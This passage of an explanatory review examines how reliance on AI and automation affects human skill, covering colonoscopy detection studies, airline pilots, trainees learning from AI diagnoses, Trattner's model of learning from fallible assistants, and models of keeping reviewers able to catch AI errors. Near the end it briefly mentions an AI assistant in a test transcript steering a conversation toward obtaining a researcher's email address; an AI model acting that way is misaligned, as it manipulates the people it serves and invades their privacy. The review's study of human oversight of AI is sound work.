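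Doctors who have forgotten a skill need retraining, but those who have stopped looking carefully may recover within days of working without the software. In both cases, a hospital that relied on its doctors when the software broke down would get worse results than their records from before it was introduced suggest.

### Studies from Norway and Japan

A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Later research gives reasons to doubt that the effect is large or lasting.

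Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of detection software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of colonoscopies before they had the software, 26.7 per cent while they used it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for differences between doctors, the results were compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points between the first and last phases to a rise of about 2. A loss as large as the one in the Polish study therefore looks unlikely in this group.

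The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with the software and was 36.3 per cent after they stopped using it. But they do not seem to have kept any of the gain, because much of the final figure reflects which doctors did most of the work in the last phase. Three of the seven did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in that phase, and all three had low rates. The seven also took well over a year on average to get from the first phase to the last, and ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

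Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. An effect that fades once doctors stop using the software would fit both studies, and would suggest changed habits more than lost knowledge. But the experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it. If they paid it little attention, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The 5-millimetre threshold also excluded the smallest polyps, which this kind of software is best at helping doctors find.

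*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results from Japan. The researchers installed detection software in half of a hospital's endoscopy rooms and followed the doctors for three years. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53. Doctors whose detection rate had been at least 25 per cent before the software arrived continued to improve in the rooms without it. The rates of doctors who had started below 25 per cent did not change significantly.

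All the doctors were exposed to the software, so the study cannot show how much the better ones would have improved without it. The two groups of patients may also have differed. In a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that doctors had found significantly more invasive cancers without the software than with it, and suggested that the software might distract doctors with trivial growths. *Reply to Henry and East* gives the numbers as 31 without the software and 16 with it. It argues that these cancers averaged about 2 centimetres across and were easy to see without help, so the difference probably came from unmeasured differences between the patients. That is plausible, but such differences would also make the study's reassuring result less certain.

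*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the Japanese study, wrongly states that detection in Poland fell especially among less experienced doctors. All the Polish doctors were highly experienced. The editorial also notes that the Japanese team included developers of the software.

The colonoscopy studies give moderate reason to think that experienced doctors who often have AI may search less carefully in the colonoscopies they do without it. They provide little evidence that doctors permanently lose the ability to find adenomas. None followed doctors who had used AI for nearly every colonoscopy over many years, the situation that Bainbridge's argument about operators addresses.

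### What pilots lose first

Many airline pilots have let automation do most of the flying for much of their careers. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read their instruments and control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

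A pilot who has lost these abilities can hold a course accurately without knowing whether it is the right one. Oversight depends most on this part of the job, because someone has to know where the aircraft should be to notice that the automation is taking it somewhere else. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) compares the result with a 1998 review of research on unused skills, which found that people lose cognitive skills and those requiring accuracy faster than physical ones.

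Casner's team also asked the pilots what they were thinking about during the flights. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was flying tended to do worse at the cognitive tasks. Pilots who keep following the flight in their heads may preserve the skill without touching the controls. But pilots who are good at navigation may also find it easier to stay interested, and a study of 16 pilots is too small to distinguish between these explanations.

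Pilots' hand-flying skills can deteriorate too. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand, which meant following radio signals down to the runway and continually correcting small deviations. Recent flying practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school. Gan and Gan also cite a 2010 simulator study that found a similar link between recent flying and performance.

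The results of Casner and of Haslbeck and Hoermann are compatible, because hand-flying can hold up better than navigation and still get worse without practice, especially in precise tasks. Both studies are limited because they tested each pilot at only one point in their career. Pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with, or may enjoy it because they are good at it. The Polish colonoscopy study at least compared the same doctors before and after their exposure to automation.

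Despite limited evidence, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines in 2013 to include manual flying in both training and ordinary flights. It reported an increase in manual handling errors and reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual skills. Later that year, a working group of government and industry representatives also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

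In 2016, the Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at manual flight. The agency was not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not easily tell whether they were following the advice.

The binding rule on recent practice requires only that an airline pilot has made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet this requirement while the autopilot flies almost all of every journey and the map display shows the aircraft's position throughout. The rule therefore does little to preserve the navigational thinking that Casner's pilots found hardest.

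### Trainees who learned from an AI's diagnoses

Experts who use AI routinely may get less practice or pay less attention, but beginners can use the same kind of software to learn what to look for. A small Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), provides tentative evidence of this. It compared six doctors after their training, and those who had learned colonoscopy with detection software did better on quality measures than those trained conventionally.

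Better evidence comes from two randomised experiments at a large teaching hospital in China. In the first, described in *Tool and tutor?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues taught 336 medical trainees to judge from CT scans whether a growth in the lung was cancerous. The trainees averaged about 23 years old and were new to diagnosing from scans. After a one-hour lecture, they watched a 25-minute video in which an instructor went through ten real cases. In one version, an AI had outlined the growth, listed seven of its features, such as volume and location, and estimated the probability of cancer. The other version covered the same cases without the AI.

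The trainees then classified 30 new scans, half of them cancerous, either alone or with the AI's help. The 3 per cent who did best won about $29 each. The table shows the average share of scans that each group of 84 trainees classified correctly.

| | Tested without AI | Tested with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Trained with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Among those who worked alone, training with AI led to about one more correct answer per 30 scans. The difference is statistically significant, but the 95 per cent interval runs from almost zero to 6.3 percentage points. The gain came from fewer false alarms. Trainees who had learned with AI found slightly fewer of the cancers, 74.7 per cent against about 79 per cent, though this could be chance. If that drop is real, a hospital might not regard the overall result as an improvement.

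The second experiment, with 240 other trainees, produced a larger effect. One group used the AI for the first 15 scans and judged the last 15 alone, while another worked alone throughout. On the last 15 scans, those who had used the AI were right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the others. They also found more of the cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The opposite happened to people who had used an assistant for fraction problems, even though both AIs gave their answers freely.

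The contrast may be partly because the trainees could not finish the task by copying the AI's answer. The researchers had warned them that the AI was sometimes wrong, and the AI gave a probability, which they had to weigh against a scan they could still see. They also had some reason to be accurate, unlike the people doing fractions for a fixed fee.

The AI gave the trainees examples rather than feedback. As He and colleagues point out, a trainee who disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong. But it was right on 25 of the 30 test scans, far more often than the trainees were on their own, so most of its readings were good examples to learn from. Another group saw only the outlined growth and the probability during the video, without the list of features. They still did better alone than those trained without AI, with 82.4 per cent correct on the last 15 scans. They had apparently worked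 out some of the relevant features for themselves, as pupils can learn a method from worked examples.

Learning from the same AI may also have made the trainees' mistakes more alike, which matters to a hospital that relies on second opinions. He and colleagues calculated how often a majority of three trainees would be right. For those who had trained with AI and worked alone, the majority would be right 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 79.7 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. That is a shortfall of 6.4 points, compared with about 5 points for those who had never had AI.

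These experiments show that people can use an accurate AI without becoming dependent on it, but not that a doctor can use one every day for years without losing skill. The trainees had little skill to lose, used the AI only briefly, and had to reach their own diagnosis each time. But the colonoscopy software did part of the search for people who already knew what an adenoma looked like, so they had less to learn from it and it was easier for them to look less carefully.

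### Whether the aid's errors mattered

The researchers did not vary how often the aid was wrong, so we cannot tell from these studies whether its errors preserved or damaged anyone's skill. In aviation, the usual explanation for skill loss is lack of practice, which would apply even to an autopilot that never failed. Real failures are also too rare to give pilots much practice.

Doctors notice some of colonoscopy software's errors much more easily than others. If it marks a fold in the bowel as a polyp, the doctor can usually see the mistake. If both the software and the doctor miss an adenoma, nobody finds out, except perhaps years later. Doctors may therefore learn that the software raises false alarms without learning how often it misses something. In a survey of 124 doctors at American veterans' hospitals, half thought the software raised too many false alarms and a quarter worried about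 relying on it too much, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*.

False alarms might even protect doctors' skills by discouraging them from relying on the software. Pedersen and colleagues mention that some Norwegian doctors found the false markings tiring, and suggest that the experienced ones may have been reluctant to use the software. That could explain why it did not help them and why they did no worse after giving it up. But the Polish doctors presumably saw false alarms too, and neither team reported how each doctor's detection changed with the number of errors they had seen.

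The Chinese experiments show a little more because the researchers knew which of the AI's diagnoses were wrong. Trainees in the second experiment rejected the AI's diagnosis on 76 per cent of the scans it got wrong and only 14 per cent of those it got right, so they were not just copying it. Its errors may have made them examine those scans more closely, or the scans may have been easy for people to diagnose.

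In the first experiment, training with AI did not make trainees better at catching its errors. Among those who had AI help during the test, trainees who had also trained with it accepted more of its correct diagnoses than those who had trained without it. But they rejected 65.5 per cent of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 66.7 per cent for the other group.

He and his colleagues also report a second analysis, in which training with AI did seem to help people override it. They count the AI's answer as "cancer" only when it gives a probability of at least 95 per cent, which makes it wrong on 13 scans instead of five. A trainee who saw an estimate of 80 per cent and correctly answered "cancer" therefore counts as having overruled the AI, although most people would say the trainee had followed its advice.

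## A model of when an erring assistant teaches more

No experiment described so far gave people assistants that differed only in accuracy and then tested those people without help months later. In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) predicts what such an experiment would find. Trattner published the paper in October 2026 and has not yet collected data to test the theory.

The model covers a narrow kind of practice, in which people judge whether some evidence supports a claim while an assistant offers its own verdict. After each answer, a source other than the assistant gives them a correct explanation that names the rule deciding the case. A learner who copies a wrong verdict therefore finds out at once, whereas most chatbot mistakes go uncorrected.

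Trattner's central claim is that under these conditions, an assistant's errors help people learn only by prompting them to check the evidence. People may therefore learn less from an assistant that is always right than from one that sometimes errs, a possibility Trattner calls the accuracy paradox. But people learn as much from a check the exercise requires as from one they make out of suspicion, so if they have to check every answer, the errors should make no difference.

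### Exercises that people can and cannot copy

In one of Trattner's examples, the claim is that a sports drink improves performance in adults who do not exercise regularly, and the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. The evidence is insufficient because a finding may not hold for people unlike those in the study. If learners only have to give a verdict, they can copy "insufficient" from the assistant without reading about the trial.

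In a different exercise, learners see several changes to the trial and say which would alter the right verdict. The researchers might have run the trial for ten weeks instead of eight, measured cycling instead of running, chosen younger athletes, or chosen adults who do not exercise regularly. Only the last change would make the trial relevant to the claim. The assistant's verdict does not reveal this, so learners have to apply the rule or guess. An experimenter would therefore need to look for signs that they had examined the evidence.

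### How people decide whether to check

When people can copy, they check more often if they think the assistant is unreliable. Trattner assumes that they combine what someone told them about its reliability with what they have seen:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\kappa\rho_0+m}{\kappa+n}$$

Here $\hat\rho$ is perceived reliability and $\rho_0$ is the reliability people were told to expect. They have seen $n$ of the assistant's answers, and $m$ of those were right. The weight they give to what they were told, measured as a number of answers, is $\kappa$.

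Suppose a learner hears that the assistant is right 80 per cent of the time and gives this as much weight as five answers, so $\rho_0$ is 0.8 and $\kappa$ is 5. If the next 20 answers are all right, perceived reliability rises to (4 + 20)/25, or 0.96. If only 16 of the 20 are right, it stays at (4 + 16)/25, or 0.80. A learner who gave the statement as much weight as 20 answers would reach only 0.90 after 20 right ones. Learners who are told about errors but never see any therefore come to doubt the assistant less, while actual errors at the stated rate sustain their doubt.

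The rule also implies that the more reliable a learner expects an assistant to be, the longer the learner takes to return to that belief after an error. If the first answer is wrong, a learner who expected 80 per cent reliability returns to that belief after four right answers, while one who expected 95 per cent needs 19.

There is some evidence that people revise their beliefs in roughly this way. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), participants at first believed that an AI was right about 65 per cent of the time when it reported 50 per cent confidence. Their estimates became more accurate as they saw its results, although some participants did not learn.

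The chance that a learner checks a particular answer is then

$$q=T+(1-T)\,f(\hat\rho)$$

where $T$ is 1 if the exercise requires a check and 0 if the learner can copy. The function $f$ gives the chance of a voluntary check. It falls as perceived reliability rises, and also depends on how much effort a check takes and how confident people are in their own judgment. When $T$ is 1, the second term disappears and the learner always checks, whatever they think of the assistant.

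Trattner does not know the true shape of $f$ and tried many versions in simulations. With values from the middle of the simulated ranges, an average person would check 62 per cent of answers at a perceived reliability of 0.80, 18 per cent at 0.96, and 12 per cent if they thought the assistant was always right. In this example, 20 right answers in a row remove most of the benefit of hearing about the errors.

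The results from the Berlin spacecraft simulator do not fully fit the checking rule. Students kept checking nearly everything even as they regained trust in the aid, although people with an easier way to finish the task might have stopped checking.

In Trattner's model, each check strengthens the learner's memory of the rule, even if the learner reaches the wrong answer. Reading the explanation without checking first strengthens it much less. The memory then fades, but more slowly if the learner spread the checks over several weeks.

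### What Trattner predicts

If the assistant is always right, people who had to check its answers should judge new claims better months later than people who could copy them. Among those who could copy, being told that the assistant sometimes errs should help, even if it never errs. Seeing actual errors should help more, because the doubt lasts. Among people who had to check, neither the warning nor the errors should make any difference.

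Trattner thinks the riskiest of these predictions is that merely hearing about errors helps, because a warning protected simulator operators less than experiencing a failure did. If the prediction is right, a teacher could get some of the benefit of a fallible assistant by stating an error rate, without giving anyone a wrong answer. The rate would have to be honest, and a general notice that an AI can make mistakes would probably help less because it gives no rate.

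Extra effort should not help by itself. Trattner proposes giving some learners a task that takes as long as the exercise about changing the trial but does not require the rule. These learners should learn no more than people who copy. People should also improve only on the rules they practised. Learning to ask who took part in a trial does not teach someone to ask whether it measured the right outcome.

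Trattner ran the model with 1,000 sets of assumptions to see how large the effects might be. In each run, 300 simulated people practised on 24 claims over three weekly sessions and took a test 90 days later. The test score is the average of their accuracy on claims they should accept, claims they should reject and claims they should leave undecided, so anyone who gave the same verdict every time would score 33 out of 100. The table shows the average share of claims checked and the median gain over people who could copy from an assistant they believed was always right.

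| Conditions during practice | Claims checked | Gain after 90 days, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Can copy; assistant always right, as stated | 16% | – |
| Can copy; assistant said to err but never does | 40% | 2.4 |
| Can copy; assistant errs at the stated rate | 57% | 3.6 |
| Must check; assistant always right | 100% | 5.8 |

These results follow from the model's assumptions and are not findings about people. Trattner assumed that people learn from checking and check more when they doubt the assistant, so the simulation could hardly have shown that doubt was useless. The gains also vary a good deal. In the last row, the middle 80 per cent of simulations gave gains of 1.3 to 13.9 points.

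The most important assumption is that people learn little from an explanation when they have not checked the evidence first. In the main simulations, reading an explanation alone taught people at most 30 per cent as much as checking did. When Trattner raised this to 60 per cent, the largest gain fell from 5.8 points to 1.0, and at 90 per cent all the gains nearly vanished. Research on worked examples gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because beginners can learn a lot by studying a correct solution. People probably learn less from reading an explanation after carelessly copying an answer than from studying a solution, but nobody knows how much less.

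Even if Trattner is right about everything, the theory is a poor argument for making an assistant less accurate. In the simulations, people learned most when they had to check an assistant that never made a mistake. Errors would be worth having only where a teacher or employer could not change the task to require checking.

### Other ways that errors might work

Doubt might make people think harder when they check, as well as making them more likely to check. A suspicious learner might examine the trial more closely or pay more attention to the explanation. If so, doubt should still help a little when the exercise requires checking. Errors might also teach directly, because people remember the contrast between a wrong answer and its correction. In that case, real errors should help even people who have to check, and merely hearing about errors should have no effect.

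A less encouraging possibility is that doubt only makes people reject more claims, so that they do better on false claims and worse on true ones without having learned anything. Trattner simulated a moderate shift of this kind. Accuracy fell by 9.8 points on claims that the evidence supported and rose by 4.3 points on each of the other two types. People who had only become more suspicious would therefore look more skilled on a test made up mostly of false claims.

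| What doubt or errors do | Hearing about errors that never occur | Meeting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Only prompt checks (Trattner) | Helps only if people can copy | Helps only if people can copy |
| Also deepen thinking | Helps most if people can copy, slightly if they must check | Helps most if people can copy, slightly if they must check |
| Errors teach directly | No effect | Helps in both cases |
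| Only make people reject more | More rejection, no learning | More rejection, no learning |

Telling people about errors that never occur gives the cleanest test, since everyone then sees the same verdicts and explanations. But distinguishing Trattner's theory from the idea that doubt also deepens thinking would take a large experiment. In the simulations, people who had to check gained only 0.9 points from doubt, even when it doubled what they learned from each check. Trattner calculates that ruling out a difference of 1 point would take about 2,100 people per group, and ruling out 2 points about 530, so a small study that found no difference would only weakly support the theory.

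Errors could also do harm that the basic model leaves out. People who have seen an assistant fail may pay less attention to later explanations, even though those come from another source. Trattner ran simulations assuming that such people learned half as much from every later explanation. An erring assistant then taught less than a perfect one in about a quarter of the simulations in which people could copy. In the simulations in which they had to check, the median loss was 1.4 points.

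### Evidence from meals and news

Some existing experiments are relevant to parts of the theory. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each idea, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, came up in three questions. People had some kind of help with the second question but answered the first and third alone. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, although it never erred.

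In the first experiment, 251 people saw the AI's recommendation and an explanation before answering. The help improved their answers while they had it, but they learned no more than when they only found out afterwards whether they were right. In a third experiment, the AI gave the explanation without a recommendation, so people had to work out which meal it favoured. This time they learned more, improving by an average of 34 per cent of what was possible, compared with 14 per cent when they only found out whether they were right. A replication produced similar results.

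The AI was equally accurate in both experiments, so the difference supports Trattner's view that a perfect assistant can teach if people cannot copy its answer. But the third question came within minutes of the others, so the experiments do not show that the gains last. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the explanations than others did.

The second experiment is harder to reconcile with the theory. In it, 268 people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation and explanation, and could then change their answers. Although they had made an attempt and then read a correct explanation, they learned no more than people who only found out whether they were right. Trattner points out that the explanation came from the AI, before people knew whether their own answer was correct. People did learn when they got the same explanation as feedback on their answer. If that accounts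 for the result, the theory depends heavily on who gives the explanation and when, and most AI assistants would not meet its conditions.

In Gajos and Mamykina's study, vaguely telling people that the AI sometimes erred also did not get them to learn from its recommendations. But the study had no group that believed the AI was always right, so it could not show whether telling them this helped at all.

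*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month, with sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four. In each session, people judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or AI-generated, discussed the same items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The researchers had already removed the six of 55 items that the chatbot got wrong, so people had little chance to catch it in an error.

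The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, they scored 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. The drop came almost entirely from people accepting fake items as real. They also expressed agreement with the chatbot more often as the month went on, as one would expect if a run of right answers had made them less suspicious.

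They probably had not lost a skill. Before using the chatbot in each session, people were only 6.8 points less accurate in the last week than in the first, a difference that could be due to chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall reflects short-term dependence or tiredness after the conversations. The study also had no comparison group doing the same task without AI, so people may simply have become bored with judging headlines. Trattner makes the same criticism in the earlier paper on fact-checking tools, and cites a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's decisions without any detectable loss or gain in skill afterwards.

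### Doubt without knowledge

A learner who decides to check an AI's answer may not know enough to find an error. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) argues that people learn from AI when they are vigilant, meaning that they judge how far to trust each claim and examine it accordingly. But vigilance works only if they know something relevant to compare the claim with.

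Kubsch imagines a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI answers that each bounce uses up some energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will notice the error at once. A student who thinks energy gets used up will accept the answer, and may reject the correct explanation that each impact turns some of the ball's energy into heat and sound.

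A third answer gives gravity as the cause and cites the work-energy theorem. It is wrong because the object regains on the way down the energy it lost to gravity on the way up. A student might sense that the answer doesn't fit what they know and still accept it because it sounds expert. Kubsch thinks vigilance matters most in this case. A student who cannot resolve the doubt can at least check a textbook or ask a teacher.

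Trattner's theory partly avoids the problem of missing knowledge, because a correct explanation follows every answer. The simulated gains hardly changed when failed checks were given half the value of successful ones. But someone using an ordinary chatbot often gets no such explanation, so a failed check may leave them with the same mistaken belief and more confidence in it.

In Kubsch's account, doubt also affects how deeply people think, which is closer to the rival explanation than to Trattner's strict theory. Rather than alter the assistant, Kubsch would train students to act on their doubts, since they will later use other systems their teachers do not control. This is also untested. Kubsch expects that giving every student the same AI would widen the gap between well-prepared and poorly prepared students.

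### How much work people must do to keep a skill

Trattner's theory covers learning a rule, but not what happens to skills people already have. Two economic models address that question. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) considers a firm whose AI is better than a worker when it functions but sometimes fails, leaving the worker to do the task alone. The firm chooses how much of the work to route through the worker. Routing more lowers output today but preserves the worker's skill for when the AI fails.

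Call the worker's share of the work $h$ and the AI's failure rate $\pi$. In the model, the worker gains skill in proportion to $\varphi\pi h$, where $\varphi$ is the rate of learning, and loses it in proportion to $\gamma(1-h)$, where $\gamma$ is the rate of erosion. Both amounts also depend on how far the worker is behind the AI and how often the AI works, but those factors cancel out. Skill stays constant when the gain equals the loss:

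$$h=\frac{\gamma}{\varphi\pi+\gamma}$$

*The Institutional Window* (Bauer, 2026), a paper mainly about legal liability, uses this condition to calculate what share of cases professionals would need to work through themselves instead of approving the AI's output. If learning and erosion are equally fast, that share is 1/(1 + π), which is 77 per cent when the AI fails three times in ten, 91 per cent when it fails once in ten, and 99 per cent when it fails once in a hundred. Bauer's own rough values give 75 per cent for software development and 92 per cent for radiology.

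As AI becomes more reliable, a firm has less reason to keep its workers involved. Singh and colleagues prove that when workers cannot leave, expecting fewer failures never leads the firm to involve them more. The firm maintains their skill only as a fallback, which it needs less often when the AI is more reliable. Involving workers less may be sensible if failures do little harm, but it is dangerous if one failure can kill someone. Competition for staff could change the firm's choice, because workers may prefer a job that builds their skills.

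The figure of 99 per cent depends on the formula's assumption that people learn only in proportion to the AI's failures, so that working through a case the AI would have got right teaches them nothing. This is hard to believe, since a pilot who flies an approach by hand gets practice even if the autopilot would have flown it perfectly.

Bauer therefore considers what happens if checking correct output also teaches. Let $v$ be how much a person learns from checking a correct output, as a share of what they learn from a failure. The condition becomes

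$$h=\frac{\gamma}{\varphi\,(v+\pi(1-v))+\gamma}$$

The table shows the share of cases a person would have to work through, again with equal rates of learning and erosion.

| AI's failure rate | Correct output teaches nothing (*v* = 0) | A tenth as much as a failure (*v* = 0.1) | Half as much (*v* = 0.5) | Just as much (*v* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 73% | 61% | 50% |
| 10% | 91% | 84% | 65% | 50% |
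| 1% | 99% | 90% | 66% | 50% |

A more reliable AI still requires more human work unless correct outputs teach as much as failures, but the increase soon becomes small. If correct outputs teach half as much, reducing failures from 30 in a hundred to one in a hundred raises the requirement by about 6 percentage points. For radiology, Bauer's requirement drops from 92 to 67 per cent.

Trattner's theory roughly matches the last column, because a check in that column teaches the same amount whether the assistant was right or wrong. The two models therefore differ on whether people need failures in order to learn. Both could be partly right, since Trattner's learners get an explanation after every case and a professional approving an AI's work usually does not.

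Bauer believes that $v$ is close to zero, citing a study in which inexperienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong.

That study shows how readily novices follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure what they learn by checking good advice. The Chinese trainees who practised with a mostly accurate AI became better at reading lung scans on their own, so $v$ is probably well above zero for beginners. For experienced professionals, $v$ is still unknown, and Bauer considers it the most valuable number in the model to measure.

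## Keeping reviewers able to catch AI errors

People often accept an AI's wrong answer to a problem they could have solved alone. Shaw and Nave (2026) measured this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* with seven short puzzles, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost $11 together, and the notebook costs $10 more than the pen. The pen costs 50 cents, but many people first think it costs $1, which would make the notebook $11 and the total $12.

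In the first experiment, about a third of the 359 people worked alone, and the others could consult a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions randomly made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others. People who worked alone solved 46 per cent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71 per cent when it was set to give the right answer and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give the wrong one. Their averages include the puzzles on which they never opened the chat, nearly half of the total. When they consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time.

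Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong. People who saw more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. They got no feedback, so many of them probably never found out that the answers were wrong.

In a later experiment with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some of them for each right answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. These people rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people given neither the bonus nor the feedback rejected 20 per cent. They also solved more puzzles than the others, both without the chatbot (64 per cent against 42) and when it was wrong (45.5 per cent against 31). Wrong advice therefore lowered their accuracy by about 19 points and the others' by about 12, even though they rejected it more often.

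Wrong advice does less damage when people would have failed anyway. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, asked people recruited online to answer difficult questions about science, long texts and other subjects. On the 122 questions where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident, some participants saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. These suggestions did not make people better at catching the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong, participants adopted its suggestion 61 per cent of the time. They got 25 per cent of these questions right, compared with 19 per cent for people who saw no suggestions, a difference that could be due to chance. When the model was right, the suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5 to 61 per cent.

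The participants in both studies were not specialists. Expertise seems to help only partly. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong AI label without an explanation made the wrong decision 66 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for lay participants.

An organisation could let the AI decide the cases it is confident about and send only the doubtful ones to people. Xu and colleagues tested this on 952 questions and found that it barely improved accuracy, from 68.9 per cent for the model alone to 69.3 per cent for the best combination of model and people. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the model's confidence did not reliably identify which ones.

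Some questions were about whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. On these, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People noticed some things it missed, such as an assistant steering a conversation towards getting a researcher's email address, though the model was better at noticing technical threats such as suspicious links. Human reviewers may therefore be useful when the AI gives no sign that it needs help, which is a reason to preserve their ability to find errors unprompted.

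### How much checking skill an organisation would maintain

Gan and Gan built a mathematical model of an organisation whose reviewers work with an automated checker that sometimes fails. In each period, the organisation decides how much routine work its reviewers do by hand for practice and how much training they get. Both cost money, and without them the reviewers' skill fades.

In the economic models of Singh, Ghosh and Dai and of Bauer, human skill was useful only when the AI failed. Gan and Gan's reviewers also add evidence while the checker works. The chance of catching an error is

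$$P=\Phi\left(\sqrt{b+K+G}-1.645\right)$$

Here $b$ is the evidence available to someone without special training, $K$ is the reviewers' skill, and $G$ is what the checker contributes, which drops to zero when the checker fails. $\Phi$, the normal cumulative distribution function, turns the result into a probability. The number 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of sound work, so reviewers cannot catch every error by rejecting everything.

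Suppose $b$ is 0.25, as in Gan and Gan's illustration, and training raises $K$ from 0 to 1. With no checker, detection rises from 13 to 30 per cent. With a weak checker ($G$ = 2.25), it rises from 47 to 59 per cent. With a strong one ($G$ = 16), it rises only from 99.1 to 99.4 per cent, because the checker already finds nearly everything. The training costs the same in each case, so a better checker gives the organisation less reason to pay for it. The organisation still needs the skill for when the checker fails, but that is only part of the benefit it weighs against the cost.

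The table shows Gan and Gan's calculations for three organisations that differ only in their checker. Each had gone a long time without failures before its checker stopped working.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
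| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker has given up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's reviewers do little better than people with no special training. They recover most of the difference within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding their skill at once.

The organisations are hypothetical, and Gan and Gan chose the numbers for illustration rather than estimating them from real workplaces. In their model, reviewers lose 15 per cent of their skill each period without practice or training, and a period could be a week or a year. The checker is down a fifth of the time, for an average of about eight periods at a stretch. Everyone knows immediately when it fails, and errors are equally common whether or not it is working.

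The model also assumes that reviewers and the checker provide independent evidence, and that reviewers make full use of their own evidence and the checker's. Shaw and Nave's participants didn't make full use of theirs, since they dropped many answers they could have got right. If real reviewers defer to the checker, 99.3 per cent is too optimistic. A checker could also make expertise more valuable, for instance by finding patterns that only an expert can interpret, which might give the organisation more reason to maintain skill. The declines among Polish endoscopists and airline pilots are compatible with the model, but they don't test it.

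The managers in this example foresee the loss of skill, and their organisation bears the full consequences of every error it misses, so they are not being careless. Over a long run of good and bad periods, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, and the one with the weak checker misses 15 per cent. During failures alone, the organisation with the strong checker misses 41 per cent and the other misses 23 per cent. A company that cares only about the total should prefer the strong checker and accept the bad periods, but a hospital might not be willing to accept them.

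The hospital could also require reviewers to be able to catch a minimum share of errors whenever the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's illustration, setting that minimum at half adds nothing to the cost with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the strong one. An organisation that bears only part of the harm is further from meeting this standard. With the intermediate checker, one that bears 30 per cent of the harm would catch 23 per cent of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50 per cent.

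Retraining reviewers after a failure may take too long. Suppose they need a skill level of 100 to meet the standard, lose 10 per cent of their skill each month, and new training takes four months to help. If they start at 100, they will have fallen to about 73 in the fourth month. To stay above 100, they have to start at about 137. They can start with less spare skill if the organisation can postpone decisions or bring in qualified people sooner.

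### Regular work without the aid

Regulators require operators of American nuclear reactors to practise as a condition of the job. According to Gan and Gan, licensed operators must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to stay on active status. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise responding to specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

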